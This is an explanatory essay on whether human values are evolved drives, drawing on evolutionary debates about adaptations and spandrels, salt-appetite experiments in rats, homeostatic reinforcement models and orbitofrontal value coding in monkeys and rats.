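# Are human values evolved drives? What values do in the brain, and how they came about

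## What it would mean for a value to be a drive

A value, in the broad sense common in biology and psychology, is anything that a person or an animal treats as worth having, doing or protecting. A person badly short of sodium may crave salt. A parent loves a child, and will give up sleep, money and occasionally life for it. Many people think torture is wrong, even when the victims are strangers they will never meet. The craving looks like hunger or thirst, while the conviction about torture looks more like a conclusion, which people argue for and sometimes abandon. Love for a child falls between the two, because hardly anyone reasons their way into it, but parents who reflect on it usually endorse it. Neuroscientists, evolutionary biologists and philosophers have all asked whether one kind of thing underlies all three, and a drive is an obvious candidate.

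A drive is an internal state that makes an animal seek some outcomes and avoid others. Genes build the machinery for it, and the condition of the body or the situation sets its strength. Thirst is a standard example. It rises when the body loses water and falls when the animal drinks, and while it is strong, the animal seeks water over most other things. Thirst doesn't determine which movements the animal makes, so a thirsty dog may walk to its bowl, go down to the stream or scratch at the kitchen door.

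That looseness may be the reason drives exist. In *On the Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the zoologist Elżanowski (2024) argues that once animals were intelligent enough, those that could choose among several ways of feeding or escaping did better than those that followed a fixed chain of reflexes. On his account, feelings guide the choice. Animals feel pain when injured, fear when they meet a predator, hunger when they lack food and, in many social species, distress when separated from the group. Each of these feelings marks a loss that would have left an ancestor with fewer descendants, while sexual pleasure and family affection mark gains. Elżanowski admits that nobody can say how activity in neurons comes to feel like anything, but only the effect of feelings on choice matters here, and researchers can study that in behaviour.

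Pain and hunger are built-in values, meaning evaluative signals whose triggers genes lay down. A learned value is an evaluation that someone acquires from experience, from other people or from reasoning. The two connect through reward, the signal that teaches the brain to repeat whatever led to it. A child who finds biscuits in a tin soon cares about the tin. (George Pugh, who built a whole theory on this division, called the two kinds primary and secondary values.)

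Philosophers often use "valuing" in a narrower sense than those above, to mean considering something good or worth pursuing on reflection, not just feeling drawn to it. An addict who hates the addiction feels drawn to the drug but does not value it. Below, "valuing" has this narrow sense, while "value" keeps the broad one.

### What a value does, and how it got there

The question of why people like fatty food has two good answers. One describes the brain today, where fat in the mouth acts as a reward, especially during hunger, and so leads people to eat more of it. The other describes history, in which ancestors who liked fat took in enough calories and left more descendants than those who did not. Both answers can be true, but writers on the evolution of values often treat evidence that a value evolved as if it also showed how the value works, or the reverse. In *Adaptations, Exaptations,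 and Spandrels*, Buss, Haselton and colleagues (1998) point out that the taste for fat may no longer help anyone reproduce in rich countries, where eating too much fat is harmful. People there still like fat, and the historical explanation of how they came to like it still holds.

The historical answer needs a measure of success, and biologists use inclusive fitness. This is an individual's effect on the reproduction of its genes, through its own offspring and through the extra offspring it helps its relatives have, which count in proportion to relatedness. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half. So by this measure, a man who enables his sister to raise two children she would not otherwise have had does as well as if he had raised one more of his own.

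An adaptation is a trait that exists because its effects raised the inclusive fitness of ancestors who had it. A by-product exists because it came along with an adaptation, not because selection favoured it. Bones, for example, are white because they contain a lot of calcium. Selection presumably favoured calcium because it makes bones strong, and the whiteness is a by-product. Buss and colleagues add a third category, noise, which is random variation that neither helps nor harms and isn't linked to anything that does.

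Another category is the exaptation, a trait that now serves a use other than the one, if any, for which selection first favoured it. Gould and Vrba proposed the term in *Exaptation* (1982) because "adaptation" was being used both for features that selection had built for their present use and for features that merely happened to be useful now. One of their examples comes from Darwin. The skull plates of young mammals have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal and may even be indispensable. But young birds and reptiles, which hatch from eggs, have unfused skulls too, so the gaps cannot have arisen to ease birth. Feathers are a better-known example. On a common account, they first kept animals warm and only later helped them fly.

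Whether a trait is an adaptation tells us little about whether it works as a drive. The anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in 1979 that women can have orgasms because men have them for reproductive reasons and the two sexes share a common bodily design. Biologists still argue about this. One rival hypothesis is that female orgasm helps transport sperm, though Buss and colleagues judged the evidence weak, and another is that it is a cue to the quality of a mate. If Symons was right, female orgasm is a by-product and was not selected for raising women's fitness. Its pleasure would still work as a drive, because it leads people to seek out whatever produces it, as other pleasures do. Sweat glands, by contrast, are presumably an adaptation, favoured by selection because they hold body temperature steady, but they are not a drive because they work without making anyone want anything.

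There are four main views of how human values relate to drives. One is that values are drives, so that thinking torture wrong differs from craving salt only in its object and complexity. Another is that values are learned from drives. On this view, genes supply a few built-in values, and people come to value other things by connecting them to these through experience, upbringing and thought. In Elżanowski's version, justice has value only because there are experienced goods to share out, and reasoning alone cannot create a value. A third view is that valuing is a judgement, distinct from any drive, which can endorse or reject a drive's pull. The fourth is that some values are by-products of selection for something else.

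That last answer concerns origins, while the others concern what values do now. Someone can accept it together with any of the rest.

### The spandrels of San Marco

Nobody observed selection shaping the human mind, and plausible stories about it are easy to invent. The classic criticism of such stories is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, by the palaeontologist Gould and the geneticist Lewontin (1979). It begins with St Mark's in Venice, where the great dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Each of the four spandrels has a mosaic with an evangelist in the upper part and, below him, a man representing a biblical river, who pours water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. Any dome mounted on arches like these leaves such spaces, and the artists made use of them, but the mosaics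 fit so well that a visitor might suppose the architect created the spaces to hold them.

Critics later objected that these surfaces are not properly spandrels, and that they are not by-products. Gould (1997), in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, replied that their number and roughly triangular shape follow inevitably from the design.

The paper's criticism was that biologists keep making the visitor's mistake. They break an animal up into traits, find a use for each, and mistake that use for the trait's cause. When one such story fails, they tell another. The paper's best example is a small experiment on mountain bluebirds. The biologist David Barash put a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away foraging. He did this three times, ten days apart, once before the eggs were laid and twice after. The first time, the returning males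 attacked the dummy and, less fiercely, their own mates. Their aggression towards the dummy fell with each later test, and they hardly troubled their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals fathering the chicks, and relax once the eggs are laid and the danger has passed.

Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males had simply recognised the dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after laying, but he had not. Another team then repeated the work on eastern bluebirds and found no attacks on mates at any stage. They guessed that replacement females are scarcer in that species, so a male that drove off his mate might not find another. That may be right, but this kind of explanation can fit either result, so neither result is much evidence for it.

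The paper also listed ways in which traits can arise without selection for them. Some are side effects of growth, as when selection for a larger body also enlarges the brain. Chance matters too. A new mutation with a selective advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established, so one that raises fitness by one per cent is lost about 98 times in 100. The fact that a trait would have been useful is therefore a poor argument that it evolved. A trait that fits its environment well may also not be genetic. Corals take their shape from the current they grow in, and people learn useful customs from each other.

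The reply from the other side starts from a 1966 book by George Williams, who wanted biologists to call a trait an adaptation only if it shows special design for a task: complexity, economy, efficiency, reliability and precision. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides put this in terms of probability. Calling something an adaptation means claiming that so many features, all suited to solving one problem, would be very unlikely to come together by chance or as a side effect of something else. Each further feature that fits makes those alternatives less likely. The eye, for example, takes thousands of genes to build, and nobody thinks it is a by-product. Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, also count a trait's presence in every member of a species as a sign of design.

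Buss and colleagues then directed the charge of storytelling at by-product explanations. Gould had suggested in 1991 that religion, reading, writing, the fine arts, commerce and war are by-products of a large brain. They asked which features of the brain had produced these things, and how. They argued that anyone who calls a trait a by-product should name the adaptation it came from and explain why the two go together. If the trait has since found a new use, they should also say whether natural selection or people's existing motives gave it that use. Buss and colleagues found that no one had done this for anything on Gould's list. They also listed thirty discoveries about humans that researchers had made by thinking about adaptation, and could not find one that came from thinking about by-products. I would not put much weight on that tally, because advocates of the adaptation approach drew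 it up themselves, and a way of thinking can suggest good experiments and still be wrong about a given trait.

In *Exaptation Revisited*, Lloyd and Gould (2017) rejected the standard itself because they thought it took the adaptationist picture for granted. The dispute is largely about the burden of proof. *Adaptationism, exaptationism, and evolutionary behavioral science* argues that anyone proposing a spandrel must first test and reject the adaptive hypotheses. *Consciousness at sea*, drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, points out that a by-product explanation requires both an adaptation and a developmental link from that adaptation to the trait. It therefore can't be accepted by default when other explanations fail, and arguably demands more evidence than an adaptive explanation.

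The two sides agree on a good deal. Gould accepted that natural selection is the only known source of complex working design, and Buss and colleagues accepted that by-products are real. The argument from design is strong where it applies, but it has limits that matter for values. Good design for a use shows that selection worked on the trait for that use at some time, but not how the trait began. Feathers, for example, needed a lot of reshaping before any animal could fly with them. Design is also much harder to recognise in a conviction about torture than in an eye, because nobody can yet identify the conviction's parts.

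### Four tests

Neither side's default is safe to assume, so each value has to face the same questions.

*Is there a dedicated mechanism?* If a value is a drive, there should be some receptor, hormone or circuit whose main function is to serve it. Brain activity while people think about the value is not enough evidence, since everything people care about involves the brain. Using a specialised mechanism is not enough either, because it may have evolved for something else. Tennis players rely on hands that selection shaped for gripping, but tennis is a recent invention that people took up for motives they already had.

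An evolved mechanism should respond to the cues that mattered to our ancestors, even where those cues now mislead, and should miss new dangers. Moths, for example, fly into candle flames. People seem to learn to fear snakes easily, but have no similar readiness to fear cars and electrical sockets, which are a far greater threat to city dwellers. A value that people reached by reasoning should adjust better when the facts change.

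*Does it appear without teaching?* A value can appear without teaching even if newborns don't have it. Most children do not walk until they are about a year old, and breasts develop at puberty, yet both are reliable products of human development. Experience may also be necessary without being the source of the value, just as children need to hear speech in order to talk. If a value appears in much the same form under very different upbringings, that is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on teaching. It is not conclusive, because societies that face the same problem may each have taught their children the same solution.

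*Does another adaptation already explain it?* The navel is a by-product of the umbilical cord, so it needs no evolutionary purpose of its own. Similarly, if a known adaptation, together with ordinary learning, predicts a value in detail, there is no reason to suppose that selection favoured the value separately. If it predicts only part of the value, the rest still needs explaining. A value might also have begun as a side effect, then come under selection and acquired a mechanism of its own. It would then pass the test for a dedicated mechanism even though it began as a side effect, and only evidence about the order of events could settle where it came from.

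## Salt appetite, the plainest case of a drive

Animals need sodium to keep their nerves firing and to hold water in the blood, and they lose some every day in urine. Most natural foods contain little of it, so wild animals such as deer and squirrels sometimes run short and go looking for salt. Laboratory rats and most people in rich countries eat more than enough and may never run short. This makes salt appetite unusually useful for studying values, because a researcher can make a rat short of sodium for the first time in its life and see what it seeks before it has had any chance to learn what relieves the need.

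### From the blood to the tongue

A fall in sodium raises blood levels of the hormone angiotensin II, which makes the adrenal glands release another hormone, aldosterone. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita, 2022) reviews how the brain responds. Certain brainstem cells sense aldosterone, and they fire steadily, like a pacemaker, when the animal is short of sodium. Activating cells in the subfornical organ, a small brain region that hormones in the blood can reach, also increases the appetite for salt. Aldosterone can't be the only signal, because rats without adrenal glands make very little of it and still crave salt.

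Rats recognise salt by its taste, well before it can affect the blood. Sodium enters taste cells on the tongue through a channel that the drug amiloride blocks. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) notes that amiloride on the tongue also abolishes the brain's dopamine response to salt in sodium-depleted rats. Depleted rats respond to lithium chloride as if it were salt. The taste fibres that respond to sodium respond to lithium too, and depleted rats that have never tasted either drink both equally readily, although lithium does not relieve the sodium shortage. They mostly leave potassium chloride alone.

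Healthy rats dislike the taste of a strong salt solution. When a researcher squirts it into their mouths, they gape and shake their heads, much as babies do with something bitter. Rats depleted of salt react to the same solution as they would to sugar, by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws.

Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, recorded this reversal in the dopamine neurons of the midbrain, which project to regions involved in movement and learning. They gave these cells a protein that glows when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre in six rats. A five-second tone came before each drink, which was sugar water on three trials out of four and salt water on the rest. Each rat took the test twice, one day after an injection of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete sodium, and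 one day after a harmless injection.

In the normal state, the rats licked eagerly for sugar, and dopamine activity rose. When they were given salt water instead, they stopped licking, and activity fell below its resting level. After depletion, they licked vigorously for the same salt water, and activity peaked higher than it did for sugar. They licked for sugar as much as before, though the dopamine response to it shrank somewhat. The sample was small, at six rats, but each rat was compared with itself, and the difference in licking for salt was clear (p = 0.003). As a control, Verharen and colleagues used a protein in four other rats that glows whether or not the cells are active, and its signal did not change.

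The shortage changed how the dopamine neurons responded to salt, but did not seem to excite them by itself. A chemical marker of recent activity showed no difference in these cells between ten depleted rats and eleven others.

The same paper has evidence that dopamine does not make salt attractive. Verharen and colleagues blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, one of the main targets of these neurons, and the rats' salt appetite did not change. Silencing the whole accumbens did reduce salt drinking, because the rats began fewer bouts of licking. But the depleted rats still averaged 323 licks for salt in an hour, while licking for water fell to about four. Other teams had earlier destroyed the dopamine neurons or their endings throughout the brain, and the appetite persisted. So the activity of dopamine neurons reflects the reversal, but some other part of the brain must produce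 it.

### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

According to the leading theory of these neurons, they signal a prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Unexpected juice produces a burst of activity. Juice that a tone has reliably announced produces little, and if it fails to arrive, activity dips. Learning uses the error to correct the expectation:

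new expectation = old expectation + *α* × (reward received − old expectation)

Here *α* is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If it is 0.1, an animal that expects nothing at first and keeps getting a reward of 10 will expect 1 after the first reward, 1.9 after the second, and so on towards 10. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) notes that researchers still dispute whether dopamine causes this learning. Either way, a value learned this way is a running record of past rewards, and the animal has to get the reward again before the record can change.

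Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether the value of salt works like that. They put rats in a chamber where a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then pumped a salt solution into the rats' mouths through an implanted tube. The solution was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as sea water. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar water, and a third was followed by no drink. The drinks arrived whatever the rats did. The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever. Some pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared.

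After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge gave the rats drugs overnight that drained their sodium and mimicked the hormones of a shortage. Until then, the rats had never been short of sodium and had always found the salt solution disgusting. The next day, the levers were presented without the drinks. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day.

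General excitement does not explain this, because the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing and approached the sugar lever no more than before. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have taught the rats that levers are things to nibble. That might explain why they nibbled, but not why they chose the salt lever. Later the same day the rats tasted the salt solution again, and this time they showed signs of enjoying it. Five days after the test, when their sodium had been restored, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the test.

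The rats must have remembered what the lever led to and worked out what that was worth from their need at the time, rather than following a stored value, because every value they could have stored for that lever was bad. Memory still matters on this account, since a rat that had never learned what the lever led to would have had no reason to approach it.

Other cues produce similar results, so the effect is probably not specific to levers. Rats that have learned to associate a sour or bitter taste with strong salt will drink the sour or bitter liquid when first depleted, even if it contains no salt. Zhang and colleagues also describe recordings from the ventral pallidum, a region that receives signals from the accumbens. While the rats were healthy, neurons there fired strongly to a tone that announced sugar but not to one that announced salt. On the first day of depletion, before the rats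 had tasted salt again, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone.

Zhang and colleagues propose that need changes a learned value through a number *κ*, which represents the state of the body and is 1 when that state matches the one in which the animal learned. In their model, the brain multiplies the learned value of most cues by *κ*, so hunger makes a food cue more attractive. This rule fails for salt, because multiplying a negative value by a positive number can't make it positive, so they add the natural logarithm of *κ* instead. If the lever's learned value is −1.3 and *κ* is 5, multiplying gives −6.5, which makes the lever more repellent, while adding the logarithm gives about +0.3. The additive rule fits the reversal, but Zhang and colleagues chose it for that purpose, so the fit is not independent evidence for it.

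### Hull's theory and what broke it

An older theory linked need and reward more directly. Clark Hull, an American psychologist whose ideas dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, held that a bodily need creates a drive and that reward is the reduction of that drive. Psychologists usually took the drive to be unpleasant. On this view, salt rewards a depleted rat because it relieves the discomfort of the shortage, and the rat repeats whatever brought the relief. The theory fits the experience of drinking when very thirsty. But if Hull was right, anything that reduces the need should reward an animal, and nothing else should.

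Saccharin was an awkward case from the start. It is sweet and has no calories, so it can't reduce hunger, yet animals seek it.

The reverse experiments reduced the need without any taste, by putting food straight into the stomach. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reviews the results. In some studies, hungry rats never learned to press a bar that delivered food to their stomachs. In one of these, the rats learned when each delivery came with a mouthful of saccharin, although saccharin alone was not enough either. Other rats did work for food in the stomach, but took only about 30 per cent of the calories they would normally eat. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk, but walked slowly to a place where the milk went directly into their stomachs. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese.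 Relief of need may be a weak reward, since some rats did press the bar, but it can't fully explain reward.

Salt shows the same pattern. Uchida and colleagues discuss an experiment in which salt-depleted mice received salt water directly into their stomachs before a drinking test. They drank about as much salt water as mice that had received none. Mice that had a strong salty taste in their mouths during the test drank less.

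In Berridge's view, the evidence most damaging to Hull's theory came from experiments in the 1960s, when researchers implanted electrodes in and around the hypothalamus of rats. The rats worked eagerly to turn the current on, and Hull's followers expected the current to reduce some drive. But when the researchers switched on the same electrodes themselves, the rats often began to eat, drink or mate. The rats were working for a current that seemed to increase the very drives it should have reduced.

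Berridge concludes that a need works mainly by making the relevant things more attractive, so a hungry animal seeks food more because the food attracts it than because hunger is uncomfortable. He advocates this theory as well as reviewing it, but it does explain why food put directly into the stomach is a poor reward, since there is no taste or smell for hunger to make attractive.

### Reward as the closing of a gap

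Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, tried to save Hull's central idea by combining it with the modern theory of learning. They suppose that each bodily quantity, such as sodium or temperature, has a set point, the level at which the body does best. The drive *D* is the distance of the body's present state from its set points. The reward *r* of an outcome is the amount by which it reduces that distance:

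*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Keramati and Gutkin allow several ways of measuring the distance. For a single quantity, a simple choice is the square of the gap. Suppose the set point for sodium is 10 and a drink of salt water adds 3 units.

| Sodium before | *D* before | Sodium after | *D* after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| 8 | 4 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 13 | 9 | −9 |

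The same salty drink is a large reward to a rat that is badly short of salt, a small reward to one that is slightly short, and a punishment to one that has enough.

The square also makes each further drink less rewarding. A rat at level 4 gets a reward of 27 from one drink and only 9 from the next, or 36 for the two. It should therefore prefer one drink for certain to a coin toss between two drinks and none, which gives 18 on average. Keramati and Gutkin use this to explain why animals often avoid risk. When the body lacks several things at once, their measure of distance lets a severe need reduce the reward from meeting a different one. This fits the finding that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

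Their main result is that an animal which seeks reward, so defined, will also keep its body stable, provided that it cares less about rewards the further off they are. The argument is short if time moves in steps. Call the drive now *D*₀ and the drive at later steps *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, and let the animal discount each step of delay by a factor *γ*, which is less than 1. Its rewards then add up to

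*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

The animal can't change *D*₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping all the later drives small. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the body's starting and ending states. A rat could then let its sodium rise to a deadly level without losing any total reward, as long as the level came back down afterward.

To deal with the evidence against Hull, Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate what a drink will do to the blood, and calculates the reward from that estimate before the drink takes effect. When a rat's sodium is at 4, a drink that tastes like 3 units of salt gives an immediate reward of 27. If the drink is really lithium, the reward is still 27, but the rat's sodium stays at 4. If the salt goes into the stomach through a tube, sodium rises to 7, but the rat tastes nothing and the reward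 is zero. Saccharin works like lithium, because its sweetness leads the brain to overestimate the calories.

This also explains an experiment on thirst. Thirsty animals readily learned to peck a new key that brought water to the mouth, but not one that sent it to the stomach. But the amount they took before stopping depended only on the total water they received, by either route. In the model, taste determines what the animal learns to do, and the state of the body determines when it stops. The dogs that kept eating when fully supplied with calories are harder for the model to explain, since they should have had no need left. For tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add extra reward that does not depend on need, which helps to explain overeating but gives up Hull's idea for that part of the reward. They do not claim to explain the effects of the electrodes. A current might bypass the calculation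 by acting directly on the reward signal, but that would not explain the sudden eating and drinking.

Keramati and Gutkin also have a good objection to the rival theory, in which present need boosts the value of cues. Alcohol cools a rat's body. If the same cue precedes an injection of alcohol every day, the fall in temperature almost disappears within about eight days, because the rat learns to warm itself in advance. When the cue came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had no need for warmth when the cue came, so the rival theory has trouble explaining the response. Keramati and Gutkin's model can explain it, because an animal that warms up early avoids a larger drop below normal temperature later.

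How well the model explains the salt lever depends on what the animal stores. A rat that had learned about the lever at level 10 and stored only the resulting value, −9, would have avoided it when depleted. A rat that had stored "this lever brings 3 units of salt" could have calculated a value of 27 as soon as the lever appeared. Keramati and Gutkin describe a version of their model that predicts outcomes like this. The simulations of salt appetite by Uchida and colleagues and by Duriez and colleagues use the simpler version, which stores a value for each action and corrects it after each reward. Uchida and colleagues' simulated mice began by choosing at random and took about 20 trials to settle on drinking. That may describe how an animal learns what a new bottle contains, but Robinson and Berridge's rats needed no trials.

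The model's fit to dopamine is more encouraging. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model until simulated sodium-depleted rats, offered sodium and potassium solutions, drank only about a tenth of their total from the potassium, as real rats do. The model's prediction errors then rose with need and fell with satiety, as dopamine responses to salt do. Its response to lithium also matched its response to sodium, but this doesn't test the model, because Duriez and colleagues had assumed that the two taste the same.

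### What makes salt a clean case

The brain and body have parts that specifically serve sodium need, such as the aldosterone-sensing cells and the channel on the tongue. The appetite responds to a taste that reliably signaled sodium for the rat's ancestors, and lithium triggers it too because it tastes similar. A broader appetite doesn't explain this, since depleted rats did not lick more for sugar. The appetite also doesn't depend on teaching. Duriez and colleagues note that the first taste of salt produces a dopamine response in a depleted rat, so they give the taste an inborn starting value in their model.

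Salt appetite also depends on experience. Rats have to learn that a lever means salt, and people may have to discover what they are missing. Berridge reports that people who run short of sodium for the first time sometimes feel slightly ill without craving anything in particular. Once they come across salt, they can crave it so strongly that they eat it by the handful. Genes supply the value of the taste and make that value depend on the state of the body.

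A value could be a drive without resembling salt appetite in every way. It would not need a set point, for instance, since a parent does not stop caring about a child who has been fed. But it would need some internal state that can affect choice before the individual has learned what is rewarding in that state. The best evidence would be a result like Robinson and Berridge's, in which changing the rats' internal state immediately changed what they sought but left their other preferences as they were. In a parent's love for a new baby, the state might be hormonal. It is much harder to say what the state could be in a conviction that torture is wrong.

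## Monkeys choosing between juices, and how a brain compares unlike goods

A craving for salt makes a rat seek salt water, but it doesn't determine how much sugar water the rat should give up to get it. An animal with several needs has to weigh them against each other, and so does a person deciding between a pay rise and more time at home. If values determine which action is chosen, the brain needs some way to compare unlike goods. The obvious proposal is that it rates everything on a single scale, as a shop prices both bread and soap. Neuroscientists call this supposed scale a common currency.

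The fullest statement of the idea came from Pugh, who designed computerised decision systems. *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh, 1979) summarised his book from two years earlier, *The Biological Origin of Human Values*. He had noticed that the systems he and his colleagues were building looked more and more like what evolution seemed to have built in the brain. He thought this was because both had to solve the same problem.

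### Scoring the options

The simplest systems that Pugh discusses recognise a situation and look up the response in a table. As the surroundings become more varied, the table gets longer, and designers turn to what he calls a value-driven decision system. Such a system

1. takes in data and updates its model of the world,
2. selects several promising actions,
3. uses the model to project what each action would probably lead to,
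4. gives each projected outcome a number, and
5. carries out the action whose outcome has the highest number.

Suppose a hungry walker can take the road home or get there sooner by crossing a field with a bull in it. If an early dinner is worth 5, a late one 3 and the risk of meeting the bull −20, the field totals −15 and the road 3, so the walker takes the road.

The number in step 4 is what Pugh means by a value. Psychologists usually call pain a sensation, hunger a drive and shame an emotion, but he counts all three as values because each weighs for or against an outcome. Some values depend on the body in fairly simple ways, as pain depends on how hard a pin presses. Pride and shame depend on more complicated things, such as signs that other people approve or disapprove. All of them add to or subtract from one internal scale of pleasure and displeasure.

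On this theory, genes determine which experiences produce which feelings, and selection adjusted those links until the mix of motives served inclusive fitness. People work out what to do by learning and reasoning, with the built-in feelings as their standard, so genes do not specify their deliberate actions. This let Pugh accept both that human behaviour has inherited tendencies and that people make rational choices. He did not think people could choose the standard itself, because a machine's ultimate values have to come from its designer, and evolution filled that role for the brain.

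His machines score outcomes only after projecting them. Pugh thought the brain attaches values much earlier, as the experience comes in. He compared this to colour. A person looking at an apple sees red but has no access to the processing that produced it. Similarly, a burn from a stove is already painful by the time the person is aware of it. Memory stores the pain with the rest of the event, so when the person imagines touching the stove again, the outcome includes pain. The brain then only has to add up the feelings in each imagined outcome. This would explain why people treat the badness of pain as a plain fact about the world and hardly ever argue about it.

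Robinson and Berridge's salt-lever experiment is a problem for this part of the theory, because their rats gave the remembered salt a new value once they were short of sodium. Pugh's machines revalue things in this way, but he thought brains didn't.

Most decisions leave no time to project outcomes very far, so people rely on learned values. Chess players similarly give each piece points, such as nine for a queen and five for a rook. Only checkmate matters in the end, and a player who could calculate every line to the finish would not need points. But points let an ordinary player judge an exchange in seconds, and they are good if using them tends to win games. Pugh thought that ethical principles, social norms, taboos and everyday rules of thumb are shortcuts of this kind. People take many of them from their society, and they are ultimately good or bad depending on whether they lead to outcomes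 that the built-in values favour.

He added in a note that some chess programs choose moves by points alone. The points are such a program's primary values, because it has nothing further to check them against. So whether a value is a short cut depends on how the system uses it, and the same rule could be a short cut for one person and an end in itself for another.

Pugh expected to wait many years for a scientific verdict on his theory. Researchers can test the score most directly, because if the brain gives unlike goods numbers on one scale, the activity of some neurons should follow those numbers.

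### One drop of A for three of B

In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) looked for such neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices, offered in amounts that varied from trial to trial. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes just behind the eyes.

A monkey that prefers juice A to juice B takes A when offered one drop of each. As the amount of B rises, the monkey picks B more often, and at some point it chooses each about half the time. If this happens at one drop of A against three of B, then a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey on that day. Experimenters can work this out from the monkey's choices alone, without knowing why it prefers A.

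Later experiments by the same laboratory describe these choices with a curve. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, use an equation that, leaving aside the order of the offers, comes to this:

probability of choosing B = Φ(*η* × [log(drops of B ÷ drops of A) − log *ρ*])

Φ is a standard function that turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming one half. *ρ* is the relative value, here 3, and *η* measures how reliably the monkey picks the better offer. If the monkey is offered one drop of A or four of B, it takes B about 87 per cent of the time when *η* is 4, but only about 72 per cent when *η* is 2. In both cases it is indifferent between one drop of A and three of B. An animal can therefore become less reliable without a change in the relative value it places on the juices, and experiments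 on the brain can look for changes in *η* and *ρ* separately.

The recordings revealed three groups of neurons. Offer value cells track the value of one of the juices on offer, regardless of which juice the monkey chooses. Chosen value cells track the value of the juice it chooses, and chosen juice cells track only which juice it chooses. The table shows what each group would track for a monkey that values a drop of juice A three times as much as a drop of juice B, with values measured in drops of B.

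| On offer | Usual choice | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 1 | 3 | A |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 6 | 6 | B |
| 2 A or 3 B | A | 3 | 6 | A |

An offer value cell for B could simply be tracking the number of drops. Chosen value cells are the best evidence for a common currency because they respond alike to two drops of A and six drops of B, which differ in taste and volume and share only their value to the monkey. However, their activity would look much the same if it followed the monkey's attention or excitement, which may also increase when it expects a better drink. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that the activity did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to move to choose.

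In a second paper, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), they reported that a cell's response to a juice stays the same when the alternative changes. This stability would make choices transitive, meaning that an animal that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the value of B rose whenever C was the alternative, the animal could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

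Other findings suggest that the region compares values as well as registering them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two pictures in turn, each standing for a reward. When the second picture appeared, the activity of many neurons varied with the difference in value between the two rewards. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* notes that chance variations in neural activity from trial to trial correlate with variations in monkeys' choices.

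### Disturbing the cells

The neurons might track value without affecting the choice, as a speedometer tracks a car's speed without making the car move. Several laboratories have tested this by interfering with the neurons to see whether choices change.

In the monkey experiments, the two offers appeared one after the other. The monkey could value the first juice on seeing it, but could compare the two only after seeing both. Ballesta and colleagues had earlier passed currents of 25 to 125 microamperes through the orbitofrontal cortex, which biased the monkeys' choices. At 125 microamperes, current during the second offer also made the choices less reliable. But a current that strong may spread to fibres serving other areas, so they repeated the work with only 5 to 15 microamperes in two monkeys.

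The weak current left the relative value of the juices unchanged. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, the monkeys chose as reliably as before. In 42 sessions with current during the second, they chose the better offer less reliably. They did not make more errors in carrying out the task, respond more slowly or repeat their last choice more often. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex takes part in comparing the offers, and the timing of the effect supports this. The result doesn't show that the brain compares two single numbers, since the current could have disturbed a comparison of tastes and amounts that were never combined into one number.

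Work on rats has given conflicting results. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, trained six rats to choose between flavoured pellets, including banana, bacon and chocolate, by touching symbols on two screens. Each symbol's shape stood for the flavour, and its segments showed the number of pellets. The researchers then gave neurons in the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex a protein that silences the cells under green light, and switched the light on in half the trials while the rats were deciding.

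On average, the rats were indifferent between about 1.65 pellets of one flavour and one pellet of the other, whether the light was on or off. The experiment could have detected a shift of about a tenth. The rats' choices were also just as reliable as before. The light worked, because it affected the same rats in another task, where each reward took more effort than the last. Gardner and colleagues had previously silenced the outer part of the region, and that did not change choices either.

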